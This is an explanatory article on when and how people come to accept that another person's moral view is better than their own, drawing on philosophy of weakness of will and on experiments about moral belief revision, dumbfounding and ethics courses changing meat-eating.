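# When people accept that someone else's moral view is better than their own

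## What does it mean to accept that another moral view is better?

People sometimes come to think that someone else's moral view is better than their own. A moral view can be a verdict on a particular case ("he must keep that promise") or a value people use to reach such verdicts, such as being someone whose relatives can rely on his word. Psychologists study moral belief updating, which is how verdicts, and people's confidence in them, change after new reasons, information or advice. Philosophers have questioned whether anyone can sincerely think another view is better and still not hold it. Some researchers also want to use people's judgements about which values are wiser to build shared sets of values, including values for AI systems.

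Suppose Tom has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 for it online. He thinks it would be acceptable to take the better offer, but his friend Anna thinks he must keep his promise. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used this dilemma, which comes from a questionnaire of everyday moral conflicts, in experiments on advice; Tom and Anna are added here. After they argue about it, Tom says, "All right, yours is the better view." He could mean at least five things.

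### Five kinds of acceptance

Tom may have changed his verdict. In the afternoon he thought he could sell the laptop online, and now he thinks he must sell it to his uncle. An experimenter has to ask for his verdict before and after the conversation to detect this change. It would also help to see who ends up with the laptop, since Tom could agree with Anna without acting on her view, which would cost him $100.

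Or he may still think it is acceptable to sell online, but be less sure than he was. A yes-or-no question would not detect this change. A slider running from "sell online" to "keep the promise" would partly detect it, but a mark near the middle could come from a man who is torn or from one who is certain that the two options are equally acceptable. The experimenter therefore needs a separate question about confidence.

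Tom may also have deferred to Anna. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describes deference as forming and keeping a moral judgement purely because of someone else's judgement. If Tom thinks "Anna is sensible about families, so I must be wrong", he reaches the same verdict he would have reached by seeing her point, so ratings before and after cannot show which happened. The difference is whether Tom grasps the reasons, which Hills breaks down into six abilities. Tom should be able to follow Anna's explanation and to give it in his own words. Given the reason (his uncle is counting on him), he should be able to reach the verdict, and given the verdict, he should be able to supply the reason. The last two abilities are making the same two inferences in a similar case, such as one where Tom has promised a neighbour a lift to the airport and then gets a more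 attractive invitation. Questions about the neighbour are the hardest to answer by repeating what Anna said.

Even with a perfect score, Tom might understand Anna's reasons but have changed his view because she said so. To find out what changed people's minds, an experimenter has to give some people only a recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons. People are probably sometimes influenced by both. Landes and colleagues describe partial deference, in which a person treats the adviser's word as one consideration alongside the reasons, though philosophers disagree about whether this counts as deference. Deferring is not always foolish. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising it in subtle cases. Jones argues that he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even though he could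 not see why.

The oddest possibility is that Tom judges Anna's view better but still lives by his own. He thinks hers is the better way to treat relatives, yet he sells the laptop online and expects to do the same next time. To detect this, a study has to measure which view Tom thinks is better, which one guides him, and what he does, while most studies would measure only one of these. It also has to take the three measurements at about the same time. If Tom praised Anna's view on Monday and sold the laptop on Friday, he may have changed his mind in between.

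Finally, Tom may accept Anna's view as the rule for a group. Suppose his relatives often sell one another phones and bicycles, and they vote that an agreed price is binding. Tom votes against the rule and still thinks a seller may take a better offer, but he accepts the rule. *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (2010) recounts a political version of this that Richard Wollheim described in 1962. A citizen who endorses democratic procedure thinks policy A ought to become law, but the vote goes to B. The citizen must somehow accept B while still believing in A. An experimenter would have to ask Tom separately what he thinks is right, what rule he thinks the family should have, and whether he would follow that rule when nobody was likely to notice a breach, because a single question about "the better view" would not distinguish these.

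### If it is better, why is it not already mine?

Judging a view better without adopting it looks close to contradictory. "I may sell the laptop online" and "I must not" cannot both be true. If "better" means "more likely to be correct", then when Tom judges Anna's verdict better, he already believes it, or at least believes it more than his own. It is then unclear what is left of his own view for him to hold.

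R. M. Hare gave a stricter argument about action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. A judgement such as "I ought to keep the promise" is meant to guide conduct, and it can do that only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" The answer is a kind of command to oneself, "Let me keep it." Hare held that nobody sincerely assents to such a command and then fails to carry it out when the moment has come and he is able to. So if Tom sells online, either he could not help it or he never really judged that he ought to keep the promise. If he never really judged it but still says he ought to, he is using "ought" in what Hare called inverted commas, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so.

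This seems too strong as a general account of human failings, since people seem to stay on the sofa while fully believing that they should get up. But it is an excellent warning to anyone running a survey. When Tom says "Anna's view is better", he may be reporting what decent nephews are supposed to think, so an experimenter who wants Tom's own judgement should ask him separately about other people's opinions.

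One reply to the puzzle is that judging a value to be better is different from having learned to live by it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, discusses Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing something for its own sake. On this account, the person believes it is good, is prone to certain emotions about it, experiences those emotions as fitting, and treats considerations about it as reasons for acting. Kubala accepts that someone can hold the belief without meeting the other conditions, because people have limited time and feeling and so can judge far more things valuable than they can actually value. (Kubala's own thesis is the reverse, that people can value a trashy television programme without believing it has any value.) On Scheffler's account, Tom may sincerely believe that being reliable to one's family is the better value, yet feel no pang when he pictures his uncle's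 disappointment, and not think of his uncle at all when the $300 offer arrives.

In the laptop case, this reply explains why Tom's habits lag behind his opinion, but not why he would keep the verdict that he is allowed to sell online. He needs no apprenticeship to drop that verdict; he can do so tonight and hand over the laptop tomorrow. So the reply works for values, but hardly at all for verdicts on a single case.

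The traditional answer is weakness of will, in which Tom knows better but takes the money anyway. Donald Davidson tried to show how this is possible by distinguishing two judgements. "In light of everything I have considered, keeping the promise is better" relates a conclusion to a body of reasons, while the unqualified "keeping the promise is better" is a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the first judgement to that of a detective who grants that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it. Tom might similarly concede that Anna has the stronger case without adopting her conclusion, which is quite close to the state in question. Critics reply that many people get past this stage. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine and says plainly that it would be best to abstain. If Tom is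 like Sam, he has already adopted Anna's verdict, so he no longer holds the view he thinks is worse, although he still acts on it.

When someone admits that another person's moral view is better, the admission is stronger evidence about their judgement than about which view is better, because a person's considered judgement can be mistaken. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he cannot bring himself to do it. His reluctance reflects their friendship, which he leaves out of his judgement. Several philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, conclude that acting against one's better judgement can be rational. Tom's reluctance might likewise reflect something missing from Anna's argument, such as the fact that he is behind on the rent and his uncle is rich.

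A more modest answer is that Tom holds his view with only partial confidence and thinks he may be mistaken. Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* reports that Simon Blackburn reads such remarks as expressing the speaker's worry that some improving change in himself would lead him to give up the belief. This fits much ordinary moral humility. But if Tom is 70 per cent confident that he may sell, he thinks Anna's view *might* be better, which is not what he said at dinner. If his confidence falls below half, he has come to agree with Anna.

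A harder case arises when Tom has reason to distrust his own reasoning. He may know that people who stand to gain $100 reason badly about promises, yet selling may still seem fine to him each time he goes through the arguments. Philosophers use the term epistemic akrasia for believing something while thinking that one's evidence does not support it. Some deny that this is possible, while others think it can be reasonable when a person has misleading evidence about how well he reasons. Sophie Horowitz argues that it is rationally unstable, because doubts about one's reasoning should normally lead one to doubt the conclusion too. If epistemic akrasia is possible, it is the closest a person can come to holding a verdict he considers worse, and Horowitz's argument implies that Tom should not stay in that state for long.

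The last answer is that which value is better depends on the context. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. By this definition, whether Tom's uncle can rely on him is a value, but whether the website charges a fee is not. They stress that a value may suit one context and not another. Perhaps Anna's value is better among relatives and Tom's is better among strangers, in which case he can praise hers and keep his own without conflict. This is often the right description of an apparent disagreement about values, but it doesn't help with the laptop, because the buyer is Tom's uncle and the context is therefore settled.

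Their definition of "wiser" helps more with the puzzle. A person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, once he has learned to choose by it, he would no longer need the other one there, because the new value makes clear what was important in the old one or balances it properly against other concerns. Tom, for example, now goes by getting a fair price. Dealing openly might be a wiser value, which would mean telling his uncle about the $300 and asking whether he would match it, hold Tom to the deal or let him off. If Tom learned to deal this way, he would not need a separate concern for price, because dealing openly already gives price its proper weight. He can see this before he has learned to do it, so he can recognise a wiser value without yet living by it. There is no such gap between recognising a better verdict on a single sale and adopting it. It therefore makes more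 sense to ask people whether a value is wiser than theirs than to ask whether a contrary verdict is better than theirs.

### What a change of rating can and cannot show

Most experiments measure something simpler, the change in a person's rating. People read a dilemma, rate what should be done, receive an argument or advice, and rate it again. In the laptop experiments, people marked their rating on an unnumbered slider, which Landes and colleagues scored from −50 for the self-interested option to 50 for the altruistic one. If Tom goes from −20 to −5, he has moved 15 points towards Anna, but his verdict is still to sell online.

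Nor does it follow that Anna moved him. He might have drifted on a second reading, marked the slider carelessly the first time, or guessed what the experimenter hoped to see. For this reason researchers use a control group, assigned at random, whose members give both ratings and hear no advice in between. The estimate of what the advice did is then

(average change with advice) − (average change without advice).

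In an invented example, people who hear Anna's argument move an average of 15 points towards keeping the promise, and people who hear nothing move an average of 6, so the argument accounts for an average of 9 points. If Tom himself moved 15 points, we can't tell from these averages how many of them were due to Anna's argument.

Some studies instead give one group advice to keep the promise and another group advice to sell. A difference between the groups' ratings shows that the direction of the advice matters. But if every group gets advice and researchers collect ratings only afterwards, they cannot tell whether one piece of advice caused the whole difference or both contributed.

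Follow-ups also test whether the change lasts. After some weeks, the experimenter needs to question both Tom and the control group again, because people do not always give the same answer to the same moral question twice (the degree to which they do is called test-retest stability). Repeating the laptop question tests whether Tom has kept his new answer. A new dilemma about the neighbour and the airport is a better test of whether he took on a value, since he cannot answer it from memory.

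None of this amounts to an admission that the other view is better. Suppose Anna mentions that the uncle has already given away his old computer, and Tom moves the slider 40 points. He always thought it matters whether someone is relying on a promise, and he has now learned that someone is. His values haven't changed, and he might fairly say that Anna was better informed but no wiser. The reverse also happens, when Tom grants that Anna's value is better but doesn't move the slider. An experimenter who wants the admission therefore has to show him both views and ask him directly whether the other one is better. Whether the admission would be correct is a separate question. Charles Taylor, in his account of moral learning, approaches it by asking whether the new view corrects an error or omission in the old one.

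### Choosing a favourite and comparing two options

People can be asked directly for their favourite option, or for a comparative judgement about which of two options is better. Suppose Tom can take the highest offer, keep the agreed price, or tell his uncle about the offer and let him decide. If he is asked only for his favourite, he names the highest offer, and we don't learn how he regards the other two. In a comparative judgement, he can say that telling his uncle is better than silently keeping to the price, even though he would choose neither. Comparing every pair takes more questions as options are added, since three options make three pairs, ten make 45, and *n* options make *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

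If both questions use the same standard and Tom is consistent, his favourite is the option that wins all its comparisons. If the standard changes, his answers may differ. He will answer "Which of these do you go by?" and "Which of these is wiser?" differently whenever he thinks a value is better than the one he lives by. Klingefjord and colleagues ask about wisdom. Participants read a short story in which someone moves from one value to another, then say whether that person became wiser or answer "not sure". The researchers prefer this to a vote on values, which they think would select whatever is most popular and lose what people have learned.

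But their contrast changes both the voting format and the question. People can also vote for the wisest value, or compare two values by which they like more. If a vote for favourites and a set of wisdom comparisons produce different winners, the cause may be the pairing or the word "wiser", and researchers could find out which only by varying them separately.

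## How often do reasons change a moral judgement?

Most people who have picked a side in a moral dilemma keep to it after reading reasons for the other side. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*. Participants chose between two options in moral dilemmas. Each participant then read and rated reasons for only the option they had chosen, only the other option, or both, and chose again.

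People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, so the content of the reasons had some effect. But the effect was consistently small, and in every group more people kept their choice than changed it. People's first choice predicted their final choice far better than which reasons they had read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own option more favourably than the reasons against it, regardless of how they said they had chosen it.

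*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment that used nearly the same procedure with 3,001 people in the United States and five political issues: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, standardised tests in schools, and the gold standard (tying the value of a currency to gold). Each participant considered one issue and read either eight reasons for one side or sixteen covering both, taken from interest groups and websites such as procon.org. Of the 1,000 people who read both sides, 85 changed their position. Of the 2,001 who read only one side, 208 did. Those 208 include some people who had read only reasons for their own position, but such people switched less often than those who had read only opposing reasons. Somewhat more than one in ten of the people who read only opposing reasons must therefore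 have switched.

People generally kept their first choice, but the gold standard was an exception. Among those who read only reasons against their own position, overall support for the gold standard fell from 50.7 to 41.4 per cent, while overall support for fracking barely changed. Few people have a settled opinion about the gold standard, and it was the issue on which participants most often said that no reason had influenced their first choice. Many of them may therefore have been only weakly committed to that choice.

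People who kept their position after reading only opposing reasons rated the reasons they read about 1.8 points lower, on a scale from 1 (worst possible reason) to 9 (best possible reason), than people who kept theirs after reading only supporting reasons. Among people who switched, there was no reliable difference. Stanley and colleagues attribute the gap to biased, motivated evaluation. It remained when they adjusted for what people knew beforehand and how many of the reasons were new to them, and it appeared even among people who said they had no reasons for their first choice. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because people had already considered the familiar arguments and found one side's weak.

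People may also rate reasons for their own view as stronger without being biased. Someone who loves animals may oppose animal testing on instinct and then find the suffering of animals a powerful reason against it. Her concern for animals would explain both her choice and her rating. To separate this from bias, an experimenter would have to assign people's first opinions at random. Experiments on choice blindness do roughly this by tricking people into thinking they gave an answer they did not give.

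Keeping a moral view after reading eight reasons from a website isn't foolish either. Many people who kept their position became more confident in it after reading a balanced set of reasons. That is harder to defend, although someone who had expected better arguments from the other side might reasonably feel reassured.

### Verdicts change without any argument

Some people probably change their judgement for reasons other than those an experimenter gave them. In the animal-testing group that read only reasons for their own choice, support for testing fell slightly, from 71.2 to 69.7 per cent, so at least a few supporters must have switched after reading eight arguments for their own position. The arguments may have been bad enough to put them off, but people's answers may also vary when they are asked the same question twice.

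Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much people's moral judgements change when they judge the same cases twice. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical cases in which harming one person would save several. In Footbridge, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workmen is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In Transplant, the only way to save five dying patients is to kill a sixth person for the organs. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same six again, with the characters renamed so that fewer people would recognise the stories. The researchers gave them no arguments in between.

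Even so, 49 per cent of the ratings changed, by an average of almost two points on the seven-point scale. About 14 per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts across the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. The reversal rate was only 8 per cent on Transplant, compared with 20 per cent on the least stable dilemma.

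Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the same people a third time to test whether a week of private thought had caused these changes, which would give philosophers little to worry about. If a good reason had changed someone's mind between the first two sessions, the new answer should have lasted, giving "no, yes, yes". But the odds of a reversal in the third session were nearly five times as high for verdicts that had already reversed as for those that had not. This is what one would expect if many of the changes were slips or passing moods, because a single odd answer in the second session produces two reversals, as in "no, yes, no".

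The researchers also asked people whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions. About 47 per cent had, and 16 per cent said they had changed their mind as a result. Even if thought or discussion caused every change those people made, it would explain only about a sixth of the changed ratings and a fifth of the reversals. However, the question covered only thinking done outside the survey, so it missed anyone who thought harder on a second reading. People who scored higher on a test of openness to contrary evidence were no more likely to change their answers, which is again not what one would expect if reasons caused most of the changes.

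The instability does not seem specific to sacrificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, even though these set two strong moral concerns against each other and hardly anyone has faced one in life. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66 (1 would mean that people's ratings kept exactly the same relative positions), about what other researchers have found for questionnaires on general moral statements. In a master's thesis, Rehren (2020) compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires and found similar instability in all three. Some of it may be measurement error, since people click carelessly, and their real convictions may be steadier than their survey answers. Measurement error and real changes of mind are equally troublesome for anyone trying to measure persuasion.

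People sometimes change their answer to a moral dilemma without hearing a new argument. Suppose a researcher recruits 100 people who oppose the sacrifice in some dilemma, shows them an argument for it, and finds a week later that 14 now favour it. About as many might have switched without the argument. In a sample drawn from both sides, much of this drift would cancel out in the average, but here everyone started on the same side, so every switch counts as a move towards the argument. Researchers studying persuasion naturally recruit people who disagree with the argument, so they need a control group selected in the same way to show how many would have switched anyway.

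It would be wrong to subtract 14 per cent from the figures for fracking and the rest, because those participants chose twice in one sitting, when they could easily remember their first answer, and answers presumably drift less over a few minutes than over a week. The comparison between supporting and opposing reasons still shows that their content mattered. But without a group that read nothing, nobody can tell how many of the 85 people who switched after reading both sides did so because of what they read.

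### Judgements that people cannot defend

If reasons seldom change a moral judgement, perhaps the judgement was never based on them. The best-known evidence for this is moral dumbfounding, in which someone admits to having no good reason for a judgement but keeps it anyway. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 per cent of participants said this was OK. The others mostly mentioned harms, such as psychological distress, and the experimenter reminded them that no harm had occurred. By the end, when people had run out of justifications, 32 per cent said it was OK.

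Haidt concluded that an immediate feeling, here disgust, usually produces the judgement, and that people then look for reasons to support it, much as a lawyer does for a client. On this account, refuting the reasons doesn't change the judgement because it was never based on them. But at least 15 per cent of the people who had condemned the couple must have changed their answer, since the share saying "OK" rose from 20 to 32 per cent, or by 12 of the 80 in every 100 who had condemned them. The rate of dumbfounding also depends heavily on the story, and ranged from 7 to 60 per cent across eight stories in a later study by Haidt and Matthew Hersh.

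Critics have mostly replied that the participants did have reasons. Some may have thought "incest is wrong" was a good reason but guessed that the experimenter wanted something more. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that most of their participants did not believe the story's claim that sex had left the siblings' relationship undamaged. These participants still showed all the usual signs of being dumbfounded.

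In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) suggest that someone could believe the whole story and still condemn Julie and Mark for taking a serious risk. People likewise condemn a drunk driver who is lucky enough to get home safely, because he might have killed someone. The experimenter's reminder that Julie and Mark came to no harm does not answer this objection.

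In the first of their experiments, 238 people read a version in which the couple are cousins, along with a story about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a corpse. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they thought it, with correlations of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the assistant. On its own, this is weak evidence that beliefs about harm shaped their judgements, because people who have already condemned an act may exaggerate its dangers. In a second sample, disgust predicted condemnation of the cousins even better than perceived risk did (0.80 against 0.61).

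So the researchers directly tested whether thinking about risk affected people's judgements. Some of 636 participants read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing, while others read three neutral ways things could have gone differently, such as the cousins visiting Switzerland instead. The reminder of possible harm raised the average rating of wrongness from 4.57 to 5.04 out of 7 for the cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the laboratory assistant. These differences are small, but they show that people's judgements responded to a reason. They do not show that Haidt's participants had this reason in mind when they condemned the siblings, because a person who already condemns something out of disgust can still respond to a new reason for condemning it.

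Asking dumbfounded people to choose their reason from a list raises a similar difficulty, because almost anyone who disapproves of incest will agree, when asked, that it could cause harm. If they mention the harm before anyone suggests it, that is better evidence that harm is their reason, and it is better still if they apply the reason consistently elsewhere. Someone who condemns the cousins only because they risked their relationship should have at least some misgivings about cousins who start a business together. Similarly, on Hills's account of understanding, Tom should be able to carry his uncle's case over to the neighbour's lift to the airport. However, failing such a test does not prove that someone had no reason, since people who have never discussed incest with a stranger may be slow to put a real reason into words.

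### Making people think harder

Perhaps people keep their judgements because they do not think long enough. The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that slow, effortful thinking tends to lead people to judge by consequences, and so to accept one death to prevent five, while quick emotional reactions lead them to refuse. Experimenters have tried to test this by helping or hindering thought, whether by making people memorise digits while judging a dilemma, tiring them with a demanding task beforehand, putting them in a reflective or intuitive frame of mind, or limiting their time.

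Some of these attempts worked. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), for example, describes experiments in which memorising digits made people less willing to accept the sacrifice, but it calls the overall evidence unsettled. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) combined 68 results from published experiments, covering 14,003 participants. On average the manipulations moved people in the direction Greene predicted, but the effect was not statistically significant, even when Rehren kept only the dilemmas that supposedly suit the theory best, those involving personal force or close contact.

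A 2012 experiment by Joseph Paxton and colleagues seemed to show that people are more willing to accept sacrificing someone to save others after solving a few trick maths questions, which put them on guard against their intuitions. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the result, and both failed.

Extra thought could change some people's minds and still have an average effect near zero, if it led as many people towards the sacrifice as away from it. People with more time may also spend it on the same considerations as before. Most of these manipulations changed how much people could think but gave them nothing in particular to think about.

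*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) found that asking people to consider the reasons for their choices made their judgements more sensitive to moral norms, such as the norm against killing. This fits badly with the idea that reflection mainly turns people towards consequences. It also fits badly with the view that reasons are only afterthoughts, since thinking about an afterthought should make little difference to the judgement that came before it. However, the researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, as PsyPost notes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Participants may have become more attentive to norms because a norm such as "killing is wrong" is easier to state than the case for pushing a man off a bridge.

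### When a verdict contradicts a principle

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that gave people no opposing argument. Most people strongly endorse the principle that when lives are at stake, one should save as many as possible by "whatever means necessary". In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) had some participants judge the Transplant case, in which almost everyone rejects killing one person for their organs, while a control group judged other stories. Both groups then marked their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered slider. The principle appeared among several other statements to disguise the purpose.

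People who had judged Transplant agreed with the principle less than the control group did. In the second of two experiments, a randomly chosen member of the control group would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group about 81 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. About six hours later the figure was still 80 per cent. For other participants, who first saw the principle after those six hours, it was 67 per cent. So people seem to have revised the principle without anyone prompting them to compare it with their verdict. This is hard to explain as a wish to look consistent, since few of them would have connected the two tasks.

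The main weakness is that only about a third of the participants came back after the break, which left some groups with fewer than 30 people. Those who returned and those who dropped out had given similar ratings earlier in the day, as far as such small groups can show. It is also unclear what changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. If Transplant made them notice that it does, they learned what the sentence implied, and their values may not have changed. A philosopher might say that a good counterexample works by showing people that they never believed the principle in its full generality.

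Horne and colleagues suggest that an objection is harder to dismiss when it is the reader's own verdict, as in Transplant, than when it is a list of reasons somebody else wrote. The desire to be consistent may also help explain why the dilemma people see first sometimes changes how they judge the next one.

It also matters which belief changes. Condemnation of the killing in Transplant is about as firm as moral judgements get in these experiments, and it was the most stable of the six verdicts that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tracked. Many people have agreed with a slogan about saving the most lives, but few have examined it. A few minutes of reading can apparently weaken their belief in such a principle by showing that it conflicts with a verdict they hold more firmly. That is little reason to expect equally brief reading to overturn the firmer verdict.

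Short texts can change judgements more when they supply facts. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (2020) examined how people respond when they learn about the circumstances of an action after they have already judged it. People revised their judgements to take account of the new information, even though they could be expected to hold on to the first one because of biases such as preferring what they have already chosen and adjusting too little from a first estimate. This is like Tom learning that his uncle has given away his old computer. He has to change his verdict but not his values, which may be the easiest kind of moral change to bring about in a single sitting.

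None of these experiments asked people whether the view they had rejected was better than their own. The ratings of reasons in the political experiment come closest. Someone who rated the other side's reasons higher but kept her position would be much like Tom, who calls Anna's view better but still holds his own. A fair number of the 915 people who read both sides and did not switch may have been like this, but we can't tell from an average rating.

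## Do ethics courses and longer arguments change moral views?

A few minutes' reading may be too little to change most people's moral views. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, point out that psychologists have often tested moral reasoning with brief exercises and artificial cases such as trolley problems. They studied moral reasoning in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton University, where students spent a semester on arguments about real controversies.

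### A semester of moral philosophy

At the start and end of the semester, 137 students on the course and 62 other Princeton students rated 14 controversial actions from 1 (morally wrong in most or all cases) to 7 (morally right in most or all cases). The actions included eating meat, having an abortion and taking long-haul flights for a holiday. The students also rated their confidence in each judgement and how much it rested on deliberation and on intuition or emotion. The course ran out of time to cover two of the topics, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates. Students' views on these topics did not change, and the researchers left both topics out of the main analysis.

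On the other 12 issues, the philosophy students' views moved an average of about a quarter of a point further than the control group's. That average could come from about one judgement in eight moving two points further than it otherwise would have. Philosophy students were also more likely than control students to change sides by crossing the midpoint of the scale, and less likely to give the same answer twice. The largest changes were on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. Views on abortion barely moved, perhaps partly because many students already stood near one end of the scale. The researchers counted movement in either direction, so both groups' figures also include the random drift that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found.

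By the end of the course, the philosophy students reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition, and they were more confident. Those whose deliberation increased most were no more likely than the others to change their minds, but mainly became more confident. Students whose reliance on intuition dropped were more likely to change their views, especially if they had relied on it heavily at first. Oktar and colleagues conclude that the course changed views by giving students reasons to doubt their intuitions. For example, a student who has always felt that eating meat is fine might come to suspect that the feeling is only habit, stop treating it as evidence, and find that she has little else to support her view.

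The evidence for this attractive explanation is weak. On average, a student whose reliance on intuition fell by three points moved only about a tenth of a point further on that issue. It is also unclear which change came first. Suppose an argument convinces a student that eating meat is wrong, though it still feels fine to her. She will report that her new view rests less on intuition, even though the drop in intuition didn't cause her to change her mind. The researchers tried to test their idea more directly by having half of the philosophy students reflect in their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias judgement, while the other half reflected on the week's course content. This made almost no detectable difference. As Oktar and colleagues say, the exercise may have been too weak or the sample too small, but their explanation still rests on correlations.

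The students also chose their own courses, so those who signed up for moral philosophy may already have been reconsidering their views and might have changed them without the course. The two groups began with similar views and similar scores on tests of open-mindedness, which makes this less likely, but such tests could easily miss a student's readiness to rethink her position on meat. Students may also have copied their classmates or their instructor. Oktar and colleagues think this unlikely, because the instructor kept his views private and the class's initial consensus on meat and luxuries broke down during the course.

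### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

A stronger design gives students on the same course different lessons. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) used this design in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that people's enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute video with factory-farm footage outside class.

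Peter Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected the meat groups to buy less meat. The third researcher, Eric Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable effect on purchases, because he had found earlier that philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating it about as often.

About a week after the discussions, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. They saw no sign of the effect fading over several weeks. They found only one student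 who seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the fall probably came from many students buying meat slightly less often.

Students were not assigned to lessons entirely at random. In the spring, the researchers paired groups that met at the same time and released places in them gradually, so students had no obvious way to sort themselves by topic, but they could not do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants also chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian.

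A second measure of behaviour showed no effect. The researchers gave students $10 to spend at a campus restaurant, and 10 per cent of those who used it bought something vegetarian or vegan, whichever lesson they had attended. But two thirds of the students never used the money, which left a sample so small that the study could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points.

In Scientific American, the psychologist Nina Strohminger said that she wanted the effect on purchases to be real but could not rule out an unknown confounding factor. If it was real, she added, another nudge might reverse it. Schwitzgebel suspected that students had responded most to vegetarian classmates and teaching assistants, then to the video, and least to rational argument. His co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part.

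Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) examined these possibilities in a replication, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, in which 730 students in three more classes read and discussed the Rachels article. About half of the groups watched the video first, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with a similar rise in the groups that did not see the video. Even students whose teaching assistants said they ate meat themselves became more critical of it. Every student had the lesson, so there was no control group for these opinions, but random drift is unlikely to push so many people in the same direction. Some students may have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted, although the questionnaires were anonymous.

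Classmates probably had some influence. At the end of each session, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the figure ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

The researchers compared the purchases of 113 of the philosophy students with those of 226 students from outside the three classes. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent among the philosophy students and hardly changed among the others. Counting purchases of every size, the share fell from 30 to 21 per cent among students who saw the video and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who did not, though the second fall was only just statistically significant. The evidence that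 reading and discussion alone change what students eat is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change what students say.

Students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still often bought meat after the lesson. It was in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for students who did not agree. Some who agreed acted as Tom would if he accepted Anna's verdict and then sold the laptop online. Other students may have bought less meat without changing their moral view, for instance because the video had put them off chicken.

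The pandemic prevented the researchers from following the students for a year. They describe a similar experiment with a year of follow-up, in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of those students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. However, a lesson about animal suffering gives students different reasons, so its effects may last for a different length of time.

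The lessons on charity in the 2020 experiment went less well. Students in those groups read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards, they were less likely than students in the meat groups to say that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students resented the challenge, or realised from the article how much they would have to give up.

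### Written arguments for giving to charity

Other experiments have tested whether a written argument can persuade people to give money to charity. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants*, describes one that Christopher McVey designed. Participants read an argument for giving, a story, both, or a passage from a school physics textbook. They then learned that they had a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 and decided how much of it they would donate if they won.

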